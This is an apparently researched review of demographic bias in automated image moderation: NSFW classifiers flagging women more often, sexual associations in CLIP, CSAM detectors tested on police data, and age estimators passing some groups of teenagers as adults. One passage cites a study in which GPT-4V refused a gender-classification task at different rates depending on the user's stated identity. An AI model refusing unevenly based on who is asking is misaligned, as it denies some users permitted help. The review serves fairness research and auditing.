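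The gender mix is another possible explanation for the skin-tone gap, because Leu and colleagues did not break down their results by gender and skin tone together. Suppose the CLIP-classifier ignored skin tone and flagged women and men in GCC at the rates in the gender table. To produce the gap, women would have to make up about 43% of the pictures of lighter-skinned people and 7% of those of darker-skinned people. Such a large difference is unlikely, so gender probably explains only part of the gap. Without the combined breakdown, the audit also has no false-alarm rate for darker-skinned women, who could face many more false alarms than darker-skinned men without either table showing it.

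### Children, young adults and older people

Only GCC had age labels. The oldest group is small, with 223 pictures, and there are 745 pictures of children.

| Classifier | 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.07% | 0.91% | 0.37% | 0% |
| CLIP-classifier | 1.21% | 12.31% | 3.52% | 0% |
| CLIP-distance | 9.13% | 6.79% | 3.99% | 5.83% |

The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which classifiers flag children most. In both, children have the highest rate with NSFW-CNN. According to the text, children also have the highest rate with the CLIP-classifier, and young people have the highest rate with CLIP-distance. In the table, children have the highest rate with CLIP-distance, and the CLIP-classifier flags young people ten times as often as children. The table is more likely to be correct, because swapping its last two rows to match the text would move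 the rates further from each classifier's overall rate on GCC.

Even the table gives only limited evidence that classifiers flag children more than young adults. NSFW-CNN flagged eight pictures of children, and the difference of 0.17 percentage points from the next age group could easily be chance. CLIP-distance flagged 68, which is firmer evidence of a high rate, but the gap between children and the 15–29 group is only just larger than chance would explain. Many of the flagged children were babies who were naked or wearing only a nappy. Leu and colleagues suspect that bare skin contributes but say the reason for the higher rate is unclear.

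The CLIP-classifier's high rate for people aged 15 to 29 might partly reflect its gender gap, if that age group contains more women. Leu and colleagues did not break down their results by age and gender together. Zero flags among 223 pictures of older people is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.6%.

### What the heat maps show

Leu and colleagues made heat maps to find out what triggered the false alarms. The maps colour each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the score. For NSFW-CNN they used Grad-CAM, which traces the score back through the network to the regions that influenced it most. For the CLIP-based models they used RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and records how the score changes.

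The CLIP-classifier's heat maps centred on faces in almost every flagged picture. One map highlighted a woman's face even though the man beside her showed far more bare skin. Women's faces also stood out in some of NSFW-CNN's maps and, less strongly, in CLIP-distance's. Leu and colleagues concluded that a woman's face was a stronger signal to the classifiers than a man's bare torso.

Other triggers had little to do with gender. NSFW-CNN often flagged close-ups of hands and of people eating, perhaps because so much of the picture was skin. CLIP-distance flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, even in pictures without people. Some of its 17 hidden concepts probably lie close to those shapes, which helps explain why it flagged 131 pictures without people. Its gender gap is small partly because many of its errors concern objects.

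A heat map shows which part of a picture affected the score, but not why. A hot spot on a woman's face could reflect her perceived gender, her make-up or expression, or the close-up framing. The researchers also based their conclusions on looking at examples and did not report how often the heat fell on faces. A stronger test would change only the face in each picture. If the score rose whenever a woman's face replaced a man's, the classifier would be responding to something in the face.

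### Sexual associations in CLIP

One possible cause is CLIP's training data, which consists of hundreds of millions of web pictures and their captions. If sexual language appears more often in captions for pictures of women than for pictures of men, CLIP's embeddings may place women closer to sexual concepts. Any classifier that uses those embeddings could inherit the association.

Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, tested nine CLIP models for this. They collected 20 pictures each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives from Google Images and excluded any that were sexually suggestive. They then measured how close each picture lay to descriptions such as "person to kiss" and "person to undress", compared with job descriptions such as "physician" and "surgeon".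 For each picture:

association = average similarity to sexual descriptions − average similarity to job descriptions

The effect size, d, compares the two groups of pictures:

d = (women's average association − men's average association) / standard deviation across all the pictures

A positive d means that women's pictures lie relatively closer to the sexual descriptions. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For chief executives, Wolfe and colleagues found statistically significant effects in eight of the nine models, with d as high as 1.20. Seven models had a significant effect for doctors, but only three for scientists. With 20 pictures per group, small effects could have gone undetected.

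The result matters for the photograph audit because both of the audit's CLIP-based classifiers use the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. In the tests by Wolfe and colleagues, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model had a d of 1.11 for doctors and 0.68 for chief executives, but −0.07 for scientists. The model therefore links women in some professions with sex even when their pictures contain nothing sexual.

A second experiment used 280 standardised photographs of ten white women, each wearing a black shirt in half of her pictures and a black bra in the other half. Most of the nine models associated descriptions of anger less strongly with the women in bras, although the women showed the same emotion in both outfits. The heat maps spread from the face to the chest when the women wore bras. But ViT-L/14 had no significant effect for anger or sadness, so this result is weak evidence about the two classifiers in the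 audit.

The association can't fully explain the false alarms. CLIP-distance relies on CLIP's embeddings most directly, yet it had the smallest gender gap of the three classifiers. The CLIP-classifier adds a trained network to the same kind of embedding, and its gap was by far the largest. This suggests that the training images or their labels are a further cause, although the two classifiers' different thresholds could also contribute. NSFW-CNN doesn't use CLIP and still flagged women three to six times as often as men.

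Web images are a plausible common source of these disparities. *Large image datasets* (2020) used a related NSFW classifier to score the pictures in the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection long used to train image models. The categories with the highest average scores contained mostly young women, according to software that estimated age and gender. The top category was "bikini, two-piece". Young women and bare skin appear together so often in such pictures that a model trained on them may not learn to tell the two apart.

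CLIP's biases may also come from its training data. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP with 374 words covering ten types of bias, and traced some of the biases they found to the same stereotypes in a large dataset used to train such models. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) also links bias in these models to their training data. Neither paper measures false alarms by NSFW classifiers, so it remains an inference that biased captions lead to blocked photographs.

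### Commercial moderation services

These audits tested models that are free to download, but large platforms often use proprietary ones. In 2023 the Guardian and the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network tested image-moderation tools from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. According to The Story Exchange's *New Investigation Reveals AI Tools Are Sexualizing Women's Bodies in Photos*, Microsoft's tool rated a photograph of a pregnant woman's belly as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence. The reporters got similar results for photographs of women exercising or having medical examinations.

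They also posted two photographs on LinkedIn, one of two women in underwear and one of men in underwear. Microsoft's tool scored the women's picture 96% for raciness and the men's 14%. Within an hour, eight people had viewed the women's picture and 655 had viewed the men's. The Story Exchange attributes the difference to the classification, but two posts can't establish that, because an early share or a different mix of viewers could also affect how many people see a post. The scores are better evidence of unequal treatment, because even if someone might reasonably call the women's picture racy, it is hard to see why the men's should then score so low.

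The investigation shows that commercial tools make the same kind of error as the open models. It doesn't show how often, because reporters chose the photographs instead of drawing a representative sample. Carolina Are, a pole-dance instructor, told the Guardian that her photographs did not appear under Instagram's hashtag for female fitness, while pictures of oiled men appeared under the male one. Such complaints are hard to check because a platform can limit a post's reach without telling the user.

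Researchers and journalists also use commercial tools to measure differences between images, which can hide the tools' own errors. *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021), by the German broadcaster DW, analysed more than 20,000 images and websites. Google's own image software rated search results for "Brazilian women", "Thai women" and "Ukrainian women" as racy more often than results for "American women". The results may well differ in this way, but if the software also overrates raciness for some nationalities, part of the measured difference comes from the software. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) faces a similar problem because it uses an NSFW detector to compare how image generators depict women and men.

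Audits of text moderation better show what a systematic test would look like. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) tested services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft on the same collections of hateful and harmless text and compared the results by group. It found the strongest bias against LGBTQ+ people, in every service and every sample. Overall, Google's service blocked too much, while Microsoft's often missed hate speech. A test of one company's image tool may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

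*What counts as harm?* (2026) tested commercial image services on 100 thumbnails from pornographic videos and found that they flagged guns as violent but missed acts such as strangulation. The study used no innocent photographs and did not compare depicted groups, so it does not show how often these services wrongly flag women.

### Vision-language models as moderators

Some newer moderation systems use vision-language models, which are general-purpose models that take in a picture and write an answer. Unlike a classifier that returns only a score, they can follow a written policy and give reasons for a decision. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) tested several of these models on the labelled GCC photographs from Leu and colleagues' audit. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two others removed more pictures of women. Reasoning before answering did not consistently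 reduce the gap between men and women, although the written reasons make decisions easier to inspect.

The reversal weakens the idea that the gender gap arises mainly because the women in GCC have more revealing photographs. If that were the main cause, all competent moderators should have flagged women more often. However, a general moderator may also object to weapons or violence, which could explain the reversal if they are more common in the pictures of men. Either way, a platform that replaces an older classifier with a vision-language model can't assume that the gender gap will disappear or keep its direction.

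A model's response can also depend on who is asking. In *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4V to classify the gender of a person in a picture and measured how often it refused. They kept the picture and task the same and changed only the user's stated gender identity. A similar method could test a different question, whether a moderator treats the people in pictures equally. Researchers could show the moderator two versions of a photograph that differ only in the person's apparent gender or skin tone, which would remove the differences in clothing and setting that complicate the existing audits.

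Tests could also vary body size and shape. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* notes that older classifiers, which counted skin-coloured pixels, were especially likely to misjudge larger people in bikinis. The abstract of a talk at IDWSDS (2026), an online data science conference, reports that social media platforms disproportionately censor plus-size bodies, particularly women's. It adds that researchers still lack tools to detect when a vision-language model objectifies a body instead of describing it, or to determine whether this varies with body shape.

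## Tests on explicit and illegal images

A few research teams have tested classifiers on adult pornography or on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that stays in police custody. They have published overall miss rates for several classifiers, but no team appears to have broken these down by the skin tone, sex or body type of the people depicted. The size of any gap between groups is therefore unknown for both adult nudity and CSAM.

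### Explicit images of adults

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench, a benchmark that covers 11 categories of unsafe image from OpenAI's content policy. They turned the categories into 158 search phrases, which they used to find real-world images in LAION-5B and AI-generated ones in Lexica, an online gallery. Two of the researchers labelled each of the 12,932 results as safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third settled disagreements. Removing the unusable images left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones.

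Sexual images were among the easiest for the eight classifiers tested, with an average F1-score close to 0.8. The average was below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. But an F1-score of 0.8 is compatible with very different miss rates:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged images that are harmful, and recall is one minus the miss rate. A classifier can have an F1 score of 0.8 if it raises no false alarms but misses a third of the explicit images, or if it misses none but is wrong about a third of the images it flags.

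Qu and colleagues found that errors varied with the kind of image. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector, both trained only on real-world images, did worse on AI-generated ones. They also had trouble with artistic styles and with several pictures arranged in a grid. NudeNet was among the classifiers most easily fooled by small, deliberate changes to an image. These results suggest that a classifier misses more when an image differs from its training examples. The same could happen with images of people who rarely appear in those examples, but the benchmark did not test this.

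UnsafeBench can't currently show whether classifiers protect some demographic groups less than others, because its images are labeled by type of harm and source, not by who appears in them. Adding labels for perceived sex and skin tone would be straightforward, since the images are legal to hold and the team shares them with researchers on request. The main limit would then be the number of images, as the 4,048 unsafe images average only 368 per category. If 30 of the sexual images showed darker-skinned women and a classifier missed six of them, the measured miss rate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%.

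The study of artistic nudes and the 2026 test of commercial services on pornographic thumbnails also don't break misses down by group, and no one seems to have measured misses by body type.

### How researchers study images they cannot see

Most researchers are not allowed to hold CSAM, so they write the software and a police officer runs it on the images. *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* (2025), a review from the Australian Institute of Criminology, found only 33 empirical studies in the field from January 2010 to March 2024. *Computer vision-based CSAM screening* used no real abuse images, so it could test only speed and false positives.

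For *Seeing without Looking* (2022), Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues worked with the Federal Police of Brazil, which holds the Region-based annotated Child Pornography Dataset (RCPD), one of the few such collections that researchers can test on. They chose existing programs that estimate features such as the age of each face, the type of room, the objects in view and how pornographic the picture looks. A police expert ran the programs on the force's own servers and checked random images to make sure the results belonged to the right picture. Only charts summarising many images left the servers. The researchers did not export embeddings, because someone might use them to generate new abuse imagery.

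This arrangement protects the children in the pictures, but it makes results hard to check. Outside researchers can't look at the images a classifier missed to see what they have in common. Police forces also hold different collections. Three other teams reported accuracies of 88%, 92.7% and 93.1%, but each used its own data, so nobody can tell which system is best.

### Who appears in the Brazilian dataset

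Of the 2,138 images in RCPD, 836 count as CSAM and 285 as adult pornography, and the rest are harmless pictures with and without people. Annotators recorded the perceived age, gender and ethnicity of the people shown, so RCPD, unlike UnsafeBench, has the labels needed to compare groups.

Most of the children in the dataset are white and under 15, and girls outnumber boys. Laranjeira and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 report from Brazil's human rights ombudsman, in which the most common victims of reported sexual abuse were black and brown girls aged 8 to 14. Forensic experts told them that most CSAM seized in Brazil appears to come from abroad. The dataset may therefore be a reasonable sample of what the Brazilian police seize but a poor test of how well a classifier would protect Brazilian children.

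Laranjeira and colleagues warn that overall accuracy could hide differences between groups. If 95% of the abuse images showed white children and a classifier missed 10% of those, it could miss 40% of the images of other children and still miss only 11.5% overall.

More than 170 images show children whose faces are not visible, and the usual age estimators need a face. Laranjeira and colleagues conclude that current automatic methods would not detect these children. The images make up at least 8% of the dataset, and would make up at least a fifth of the CSAM if all of them were abusive, though the study does not give the number that are. A system that flags an image only after finding a child's face will miss every abusive image without one, however low its threshold. Relying on faces would also produce a gap between groups if offenders hid some children's faces more often than others', or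 if the face detector failed more often on darker skin.

The labels can hide a classifier's misses. By default, RCPD counts an explicit image as CSAM only if it shows a child under 13. Researchers can choose another age limit, but under the default a classifier is not penalized for missing an explicit image of a fifteen-year-old. Annotators also have to guess the ages, because the police rarely know who the children are. If an annotator took a Black twelve-year-old for fifteen, an error known as adultification, her picture would not be labeled CSAM. A classifier that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

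Laranjeira and colleagues recommend using software to label demographic groups in larger collections, because manual labelling is slow and exposes officers to more of the material. They measure skin tone as an angle calculated from how light and how yellow the facial skin looks. Such estimates can show that a dataset consists mostly of light-skinned people. They are less suitable for auditing what a classifier misses, because children whose faces the software can't find would have no skin-tone label, and the classifier may miss those children most often.

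### Detectors built from substitute tasks

A model trained on abuse images can leak details of them, which makes it risky to share. The British government doesn't allow anyone to train models on its national database of such images, even within the police. Most researchers instead train on legal pictures for related tasks, such as recognising nudity or estimating age, and then combine the results. Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, call these "proxy tasks" and propose a five-step protocol for using them:

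1. Ask police experts which features matter in real cases.
2. Define a related task and choose public data for it.
3. Test existing models on that task.
4. Develop a better model, still on public data.
5. Have the police test it on real abuse images, and use what they learn to revise the first step.

The researchers tried the protocol on indoor scenes, because officers use rooms and the objects in them as clues. Their model classifies a room by comparing a picture with five examples of each room type. It was right 73.5% of the time on public photographs. An officer then labelled 374 police images by room type. The model's accuracy on these was 63.4% when the examples were also police images. When the examples were public photographs, its balanced accuracy, which gives each room type equal weight, was 43.4%, up from 36.7% for an earlier model. The score on public photographs was a poor guide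 to performance on police images.

One likely reason, which the officers had already noticed, is that bedrooms in the public collection tend to look perfect, or "magazine-like". Coelho and colleagues expect this to affect how well models recognise bedrooms from other backgrounds or in poor light. If they are right, a detector that relies on the room could miss more images of children from poorer homes. They did not measure this, and a breakdown by skin tone or sex alone might not reveal it.

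Proxy tasks make fairness harder to test because the public data contain no positive cases for the whole system. A developer can test an age estimator on portraits and a nudity detector on adult pornography, but these separate tests can't establish how well the combined system protects each group. They also leave out the images the system has to catch, in which a child may be naked, partly out of the frame or badly lit. *Child Sexual Abuse Datasets*, a systematic review of the datasets researchers use, finds that the field prioritizes algorithm performance and neglects diversity, documentation and fairness.

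### Miss rates on police images

Detectors' results on RCPD have improved a great deal. NuDetective, an early program that looks for nudity, missed 58.8% of the CSAM. A 2018 system that combined a pornography classifier with an age estimator missed 35.4%. *Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with these and later ones. The table gives three of the later results. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall. The three teams used different test procedures, so small differences between their results mean little.

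| System | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model of objects and how they relate to each other | 23.4% | 28% |
| Indoor-scene model (Coelho and colleagues) | 9.0% | 60% |
| Combination of seven models (Ernesto and colleagues) | 12.5% | 7.5% |

The indoor-scene model has the lowest miss rate, but it flags more than half of the harmless images. The system by Ernesto and colleagues has the best balance between misses and false flags. It runs seven existing models, which assess nudity, objects, posture, type of room, age and gender, and skin tone. A small final model, trained on police images, turns their outputs into a decision. Its 12.5% miss rate is an average over five rounds of training and testing on different parts of the data. On a separate fifth of the dataset, the best version missed 16.0%.

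Most of this performance comes from detecting nudity. The final model reached a balanced accuracy of 90.5% with the nudity model alone and 91.9% with the best combination. With only the age and gender model, it scored between 52% and 59% (guessing would score 50%). Nudity works well here partly because RCPD contains almost three times as many abuse images as images of adult pornography. On a platform full of legal pornography, a detector would have to rely much more on age to identify abuse images. The miss rates on RCPD are therefore a doubtful guide to those on such a platform, for any group.

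Unlike a simple age check, the system can still flag a picture when it finds no face. The age model returns a row of zeros, and the final model can flag the picture based on the nudity or the room. In the researchers' charts, images with missing or hard-to-detect faces formed a cluster made up mostly of CSAM, so the final model may treat the absence of a face as evidence of CSAM. This could reduce the number of children the system misses because their faces are hidden, but Ernesto and colleagues do not report a separate miss rate for them.

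Skin tone had almost no influence on the final model's decisions, but this isn't evidence of equal protection. The other six models may respond differently to darker skin, and the final model learned from few examples of darker-skinned children. Ernesto and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's composition may limit performance on more diverse populations.

One hint of a difference between girls and boys comes from a chart, examined by a police expert, that places pictures close together if the nudity model treats them as similar. Young girls in swimwear appeared near adult pornography, while boys in swimwear were further away. If the model also gave higher scores to abusive pictures of girls, it would miss more abusive pictures of boys. The chart is a reason to test for such a gap rather than evidence of one, because these pictures were harmless and distances in this type of chart are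 unreliable. Boys are a sizeable minority of the victims in child sexual abuse images, of whom 77% are girls, according to the IWF.

A test on RCPD would need no new images or labels. Ernesto and colleagues used only the images and the CSAM label, not the annotations for gender, age and ethnicity. The police could compare those annotations with the list of missed images and release the totals.

Comparing results for girls and boys might be informative, but there are probably too few images to compare ethnic groups. If 40 of the 836 abuse images showed black or brown children and the system missed ten of them, the miss rate would be 25%, twice the overall rate, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 41%. The separate test set would contain only about eight such images, so a single miss would change the rate by more than 12 percentage points.

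### The REPHRAIN evaluation

In 2021 the British government launched the Safety Tech Challenge, which gave five companies £85,000 each to develop tools against CSAM in end-to-end encrypted messaging, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. It asked REPHRAIN, a national research centre on privacy and online harm, to evaluate the prototypes. Peersman, Tomas Llanos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention and Detection Tools*, call this the first independent, public evaluation of automated industry tools for protecting children online.

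The team consulted the public on its nine criteria, one of which was fairness, before applying them. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention & Detection Tools*, a set of slides by Peersman, May-Chahal and colleagues, divides fairness into three questions. The first is how a system performs on CSAM-related data from victims of different age groups, genders and ethnicities, which is close to asking how much miss rates differ between groups. The second is whether efforts to reduce bias extend beyond the training data to the system's operation and outputs, and the third is whether diverse groups had a meaningful part in the design. The performance criterion includes a question about how suppliers define and measure false positives but no matching question about misses.

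The evaluators answered the first question using project descriptions, fortnightly progress reports, a risk register and meetings with the suppliers, rather than measurements. For each criterion, the full report describes which safeguards a tool had or lacked and gives guidance where the tool fell short. With this method, the evaluators could establish that a supplier never tested its tool on different groups, but not how large a gap such a test would have found.

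Most outside comment on the exercise was about encryption. *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (Bentham's Gaze, 2023) praises the evaluators but calls the government's challenge "intellectually dishonest", on the grounds that nobody can inspect a properly encrypted message. Its author had sat on the panel that awarded REPHRAIN its funding. The criticism doesn't affect the fairness question, because the tools examine pictures before encryption and could miss some children more often than others whether or not the messages are then encrypted.

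### Do the tools miss some children more often?

The most direct claim of unequal protection comes from a summary of REPHRAIN's work by Safe Online, an organisation that funds child-protection projects. According to the summary, existing tools "frequently underperform" for victims from under-represented backgrounds and systematically miss certain populations because the training data lacks diversity in ethnicity, gender and age. The summary gives no figures and does not name the tools.

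In *Weakening end-to-end encryption considered harmful* (2025), Rashid, May-Chahal and Peersman of the REPHRAIN team write that without diverse benchmark datasets there is no way to guarantee that tools would detect victims of all ethnicities, ages and genders. They add that published evaluations of commercial tools, where any exist, cover classification accuracy, false positive rates and usability. The public evidence supports their claim that nobody can rule out failures for some groups, but not the Safe Online summary's stronger claim that the tools do fail some groups.

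Police work in Southeast Asia gives some support to the stronger claim. Researchers at Bristol and Lancaster developed iCOP, a toolkit that finds new abuse material on file-sharing networks, and tested it on real European cases. A second project adapted it for Southeast Asia. Lancaster University's *AI based advances for law enforcement responses* reports as a key finding that the tools police used there were inadequate for detecting local victims and perpetrators.

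The finding comes from people who know the tools well but were also developing a replacement. The project page gives iCOP's false positive rates, 7.9% for images and 4.3% for videos, but no miss rate for any group. Appearance may not be the only cause. Part of iCOP searches file names for offenders' vocabulary, which differs between languages, so a tool built for Europe could fail in Thailand even if its image classifier worked equally well on every child.

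Under-representation in training data is still a plausible reason to expect a gap. To show that a gap exists, researchers would have to run the same image classifier at the same threshold on comparable abuse images of different groups, and no such test appears to be public.

### What the makers publish

Thorn and Google supply most of the third-party classifiers that platforms say they use to detect new CSAM. Neither appears to publish miss rates by the child's skin tone, sex or age, though both could have the results. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider lack of standard documentation. Child-safety models lack model cards, the short documents that explain how most other AI models work, where they fail and what biases they have. According to the article, a safety engineer choosing a product typically can't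 even find out whether the vendor trained it on confirmed abuse images or combined a nudity detector with an age estimator.

The two designs are likely to miss different children. François and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on real CSAM can recognise abuse when the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit, while a combined system tends to miss such pictures. According to Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict*, the company's image and video models are of the first kind, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children is one source of their training material. This should help with faceless images, which age estimators can't handle. Protection may still be unequal, because confirmed abuse images come from cases that police and hotlines have already found. If those cases include few children from some regions or ethnic groups, the classifier will have few examples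 of them.

The number of files a tool finds also does not show how many it misses. The count of suspected new CSAM in Thorn's *Safer Impact Report 2026* (2026) is consistent with a low miss rate for every group or a very high one for some. Breaking the count down by group would not be enough to tell, because a small number for one group could mean that few such images were in circulation or that the classifier missed most of them.

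François and colleagues attribute suppliers' silence about their classifiers' weaknesses partly to the market. Fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM exist and switching between them is expensive, so suppliers have little to gain from publishing weaknesses. No company wants to be the first to release imperfect figures. Another concern is that offenders could exploit published weaknesses. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that a platform that knows about them can send the affected kinds of image to human reviewers. Buyers may add some pressure. A review commissioned by the British government's technology department, DSIT, reports growing demand among safety-technology companies for well-labelled and representative data.

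## Tests of age estimation

Suppliers of abuse classifiers publish almost nothing about group differences, but many makers of age estimators let outsiders test their software for differences by sex and ethnic background. Most of these tests use portraits of people facing a camera, because the main buyers are shops and websites that check customers' ages. The results are still the best public evidence on whether software mistakes children from some groups for adults more often than children from others. In a system that screens explicit pictures, that mistake can cause an abusive image to be classified as lawful pornography.

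### From a face to a number

An age estimator first finds the face in a picture. A neural network then estimates the person's age from the pixels, and the operator compares the estimate with an age limit. Developers train the network on photographs of people of known age, so it learns which features change with age, such as skin texture and bone structure.

Photographs of children are especially hard to obtain. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* (2025), which covers the age estimators in a government-funded Australian trial, explains that minors can't legally consent, so developers have to involve a parent. Many public collections also contain too many adult, Western and lighter-skinned faces. A network trained on few photographs of sixteen-year-old girls from West Africa has to estimate their ages using patterns learned from other people's faces.

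Estimates also depend on things other than age. Hanaoka and colleagues ran six algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took between 2001 and 2023. All six usually overestimated his age, with average errors from 3.8 to 9.7 years. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, the estimates varied even while he sat still, and more when he talked, smiled or frowned.

### What the average error hides

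Most tests report the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average distance between estimated and true age:

MAE = sum of |estimated age − true age| / number of people

Mean absolute error (MAE) does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates. Suppose one estimator puts every seventeen-year-old at 20 and another puts every seventeen-year-old at 14. Both have an MAE of three years, but with an age limit of 18, the first would classify all of them as adults and the second would classify all of them as minors.

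Commercial products also show that an algorithm with a larger average error can make fewer of the errors that leave children unprotected. On portraits of boys aged 14 to 17, the algorithm from the American company ROC had a mean absolute error of 4.2 years, compared with 3.4 years for the one from the French company Unissey. But ROC's algorithm misjudged only 4.1% of the boys as 25 or older, while Unissey's misjudged 10.7%.

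A signed average, which counts overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, shows the direction of the error. On 6.2 million visa photographs from Mexico, five of the six algorithms overestimated age on average, by 0.9 to 2.6 years. These averages cover all ages, but errors vary greatly with age. The most accurate algorithm was off by about four months for babies under one and by 3.5 years for thirty-year-olds. For child protection, the most useful figure is the share of older teenagers the software mistakes for adults. NIST calls this a false positive rate, but "pass rate" is used here to avoid confusion with false alarms.

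### NIST's results in 2024

Hanaoka and colleagues' first report, from May 2024, tested six commercial algorithms on about eleven million photographs from four American government sources.

| Source | Photographs | Ages | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applicants in Mexico | 6.2 million | 0–99 | Consular photographs, mostly taken live |
| People under arrest | 1.5 million | 18–99 | Standard police equipment |
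| Immigration applicants | 1.1 million | 14–98 | Office portraits against a plain background |
| Travellers at the border | 2.7 million | 14–91 | Webcam, often at an angle or poorly lit |

The main group comparisons use the immigration portraits. Hanaoka and colleagues used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and grouped 34 countries into six regions. They did not estimate skin tone from the photographs, because lighting and camera settings distort it and because an algorithm may also respond to cheekbones, eyebrows or the shape of the jaw. They left out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, such as the United States and Britain, so the regional results cover people born in West Africa but not Black people born in America.

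The table gives the pass rate for seventeen-year-olds when the limit is an estimated age of 25. It shows two of the six regions, and the last column averages both sexes across all six.

| Algorithm | Girls, West Africa | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, West Africa | Boys, Eastern Europe | Average of 12 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 11% | 7% | 5% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| ROC | 22% | 2% | 11% | 0% | 10.3% |
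| Yoti | 24% | 19% | 8% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| Dermalog | 7% | 31% | 9% | 4% | 13.4% |
| Unissey | 29% | 19% | 14% | 4% | 19.1% |
| Neurotechnology | 64% | 12% | 84% | 6% | 35.3% |

The algorithms usually protected girls less than boys. With Incode and Yoti, seventeen-year-old girls had a higher pass rate than boys in each of the six regions. Neurotechnology's algorithm passed boys more often than girls in most regions, and estimated that 84% of West African boys were 25 or older.

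Differences by region were less consistent. West African girls had or tied for the highest pass rate with four of the six algorithms. With Dermalog they had one of the lowest, and East European girls had by far the highest. Among boys, East Europeans had the lowest rate with every algorithm. Hanaoka and colleagues expected such differences between products, because each developer trains on its own images and an algorithm tends to do worse on groups that are rare in its training images. A buyer therefore can't assume that one estimator has the same gaps as another.

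Some of these figures are imprecise because they come from small groups. The groups of seventeen-year-olds ranged from 316 West African boys to 1,563 East Asian boys. Yoti's 24% for West African girls has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the difference from the 19% for East European girls could be due to chance, but the difference from the 8% for West African boys is too large to be.

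A single fairness score can also mislead. Hanaoka and colleagues summarised the variation between groups with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality and which is 0 when all groups have the same rate. Unissey scored 0.20 and Incode 0.46, which makes Unissey look much fairer even though Incode's pass rate was lower for all twelve groups. Incode's groups differ more in relative terms because some of its rates are close to zero.

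### One buffer, unequal protection

Challenge 25 adds a seven-year buffer to a legal limit of 18. The buffer exists because, as KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) explains, facial estimation can't reliably distinguish people just above an age limit from people just below it. A system that relies on it has to reject everyone who isn't clearly older.

Applying the same rule to every face protects some groups less than others. If 1,000 seventeen-year-old girls born in West Africa each tried once to enter a site that uses Yoti's 2024 algorithm, about 240 would get in. About 80 of 1,000 West African boys of the same age would get in, compared with about three of 1,000 boys from Eastern Europe.

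An invented example shows how overestimates reduce the protection that the buffer provides. The age estimates for seventeen-year-olds in two groups are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of four years in each group. Group A's estimates average 17, so the limit of 25 is two standard deviations above the average and 2.3% pass. Group B's estimates average 20, so the limit is only 1.25 standard deviations above the average and 10.6% pass. Group B would need a limit of 28 to have the same protection as group A.

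Raising the age limit for everyone helps protect both girls and boys but doesn't make their chances of passing equal. For Yoti's algorithm and people aged 14 to 17, moving the limit from 25 to 28 cut the pass rate from 9.0% to 3.2% for girls and from 1.2% to 0.3% for boys. The gap shrank from 7.8 to 2.9 percentage points, but girls went from being about 7 times as likely as boys to pass to about 11 times as likely. The share of adults aged 18 to 71 who would need to prove their age another way also rose, from 8.2% to 13.7% with each age weighted equally.

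Stopping nearly all seventeen-year-olds would require much larger buffers. Incode's algorithm needed a limit of 29 to bring the average pass rate down to 1%, and Yoti's needed 32. An image filter with a limit of 32 would block even more lawful adult images than one set at 25. A filter with a limit nearer 18 would lose most of the protection that the buffer provided in these tests.

### What has changed by 2026

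NIST continually accepts new algorithms, and the number tested has grown quickly. By August 2025, the running edition of the report by Hanaoka and colleagues covered 33 algorithms. NIST (2026) still uses the same four sources of photographs and the same six regions, so results can be compared over time.

Pass rates have fallen substantially. In 2024, Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS* reported Challenge 25 pass rates from 4.7% for Incode to 35.3% for Neurotechnology, which match the averages for seventeen-year-olds in the table above. By May 2026, the lowest rate was 1.7%, for Dermalog's newest algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The rate for Dermalog's 2024 algorithm was 13.4%.

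The gaps between groups have probably narrowed too, at least in percentage points. If Dermalog's 1.7% is again an average of twelve groups, no group can have a pass rate much above 20%, and even that would require a rate of zero in the other eleven. In 2024 Dermalog's algorithm passed 31% of East European girls and 4% of East European boys. Its widest gap has therefore shrunk from 27 points to at most about 20, and likely far less. The ratio between groups could still be as large as before.

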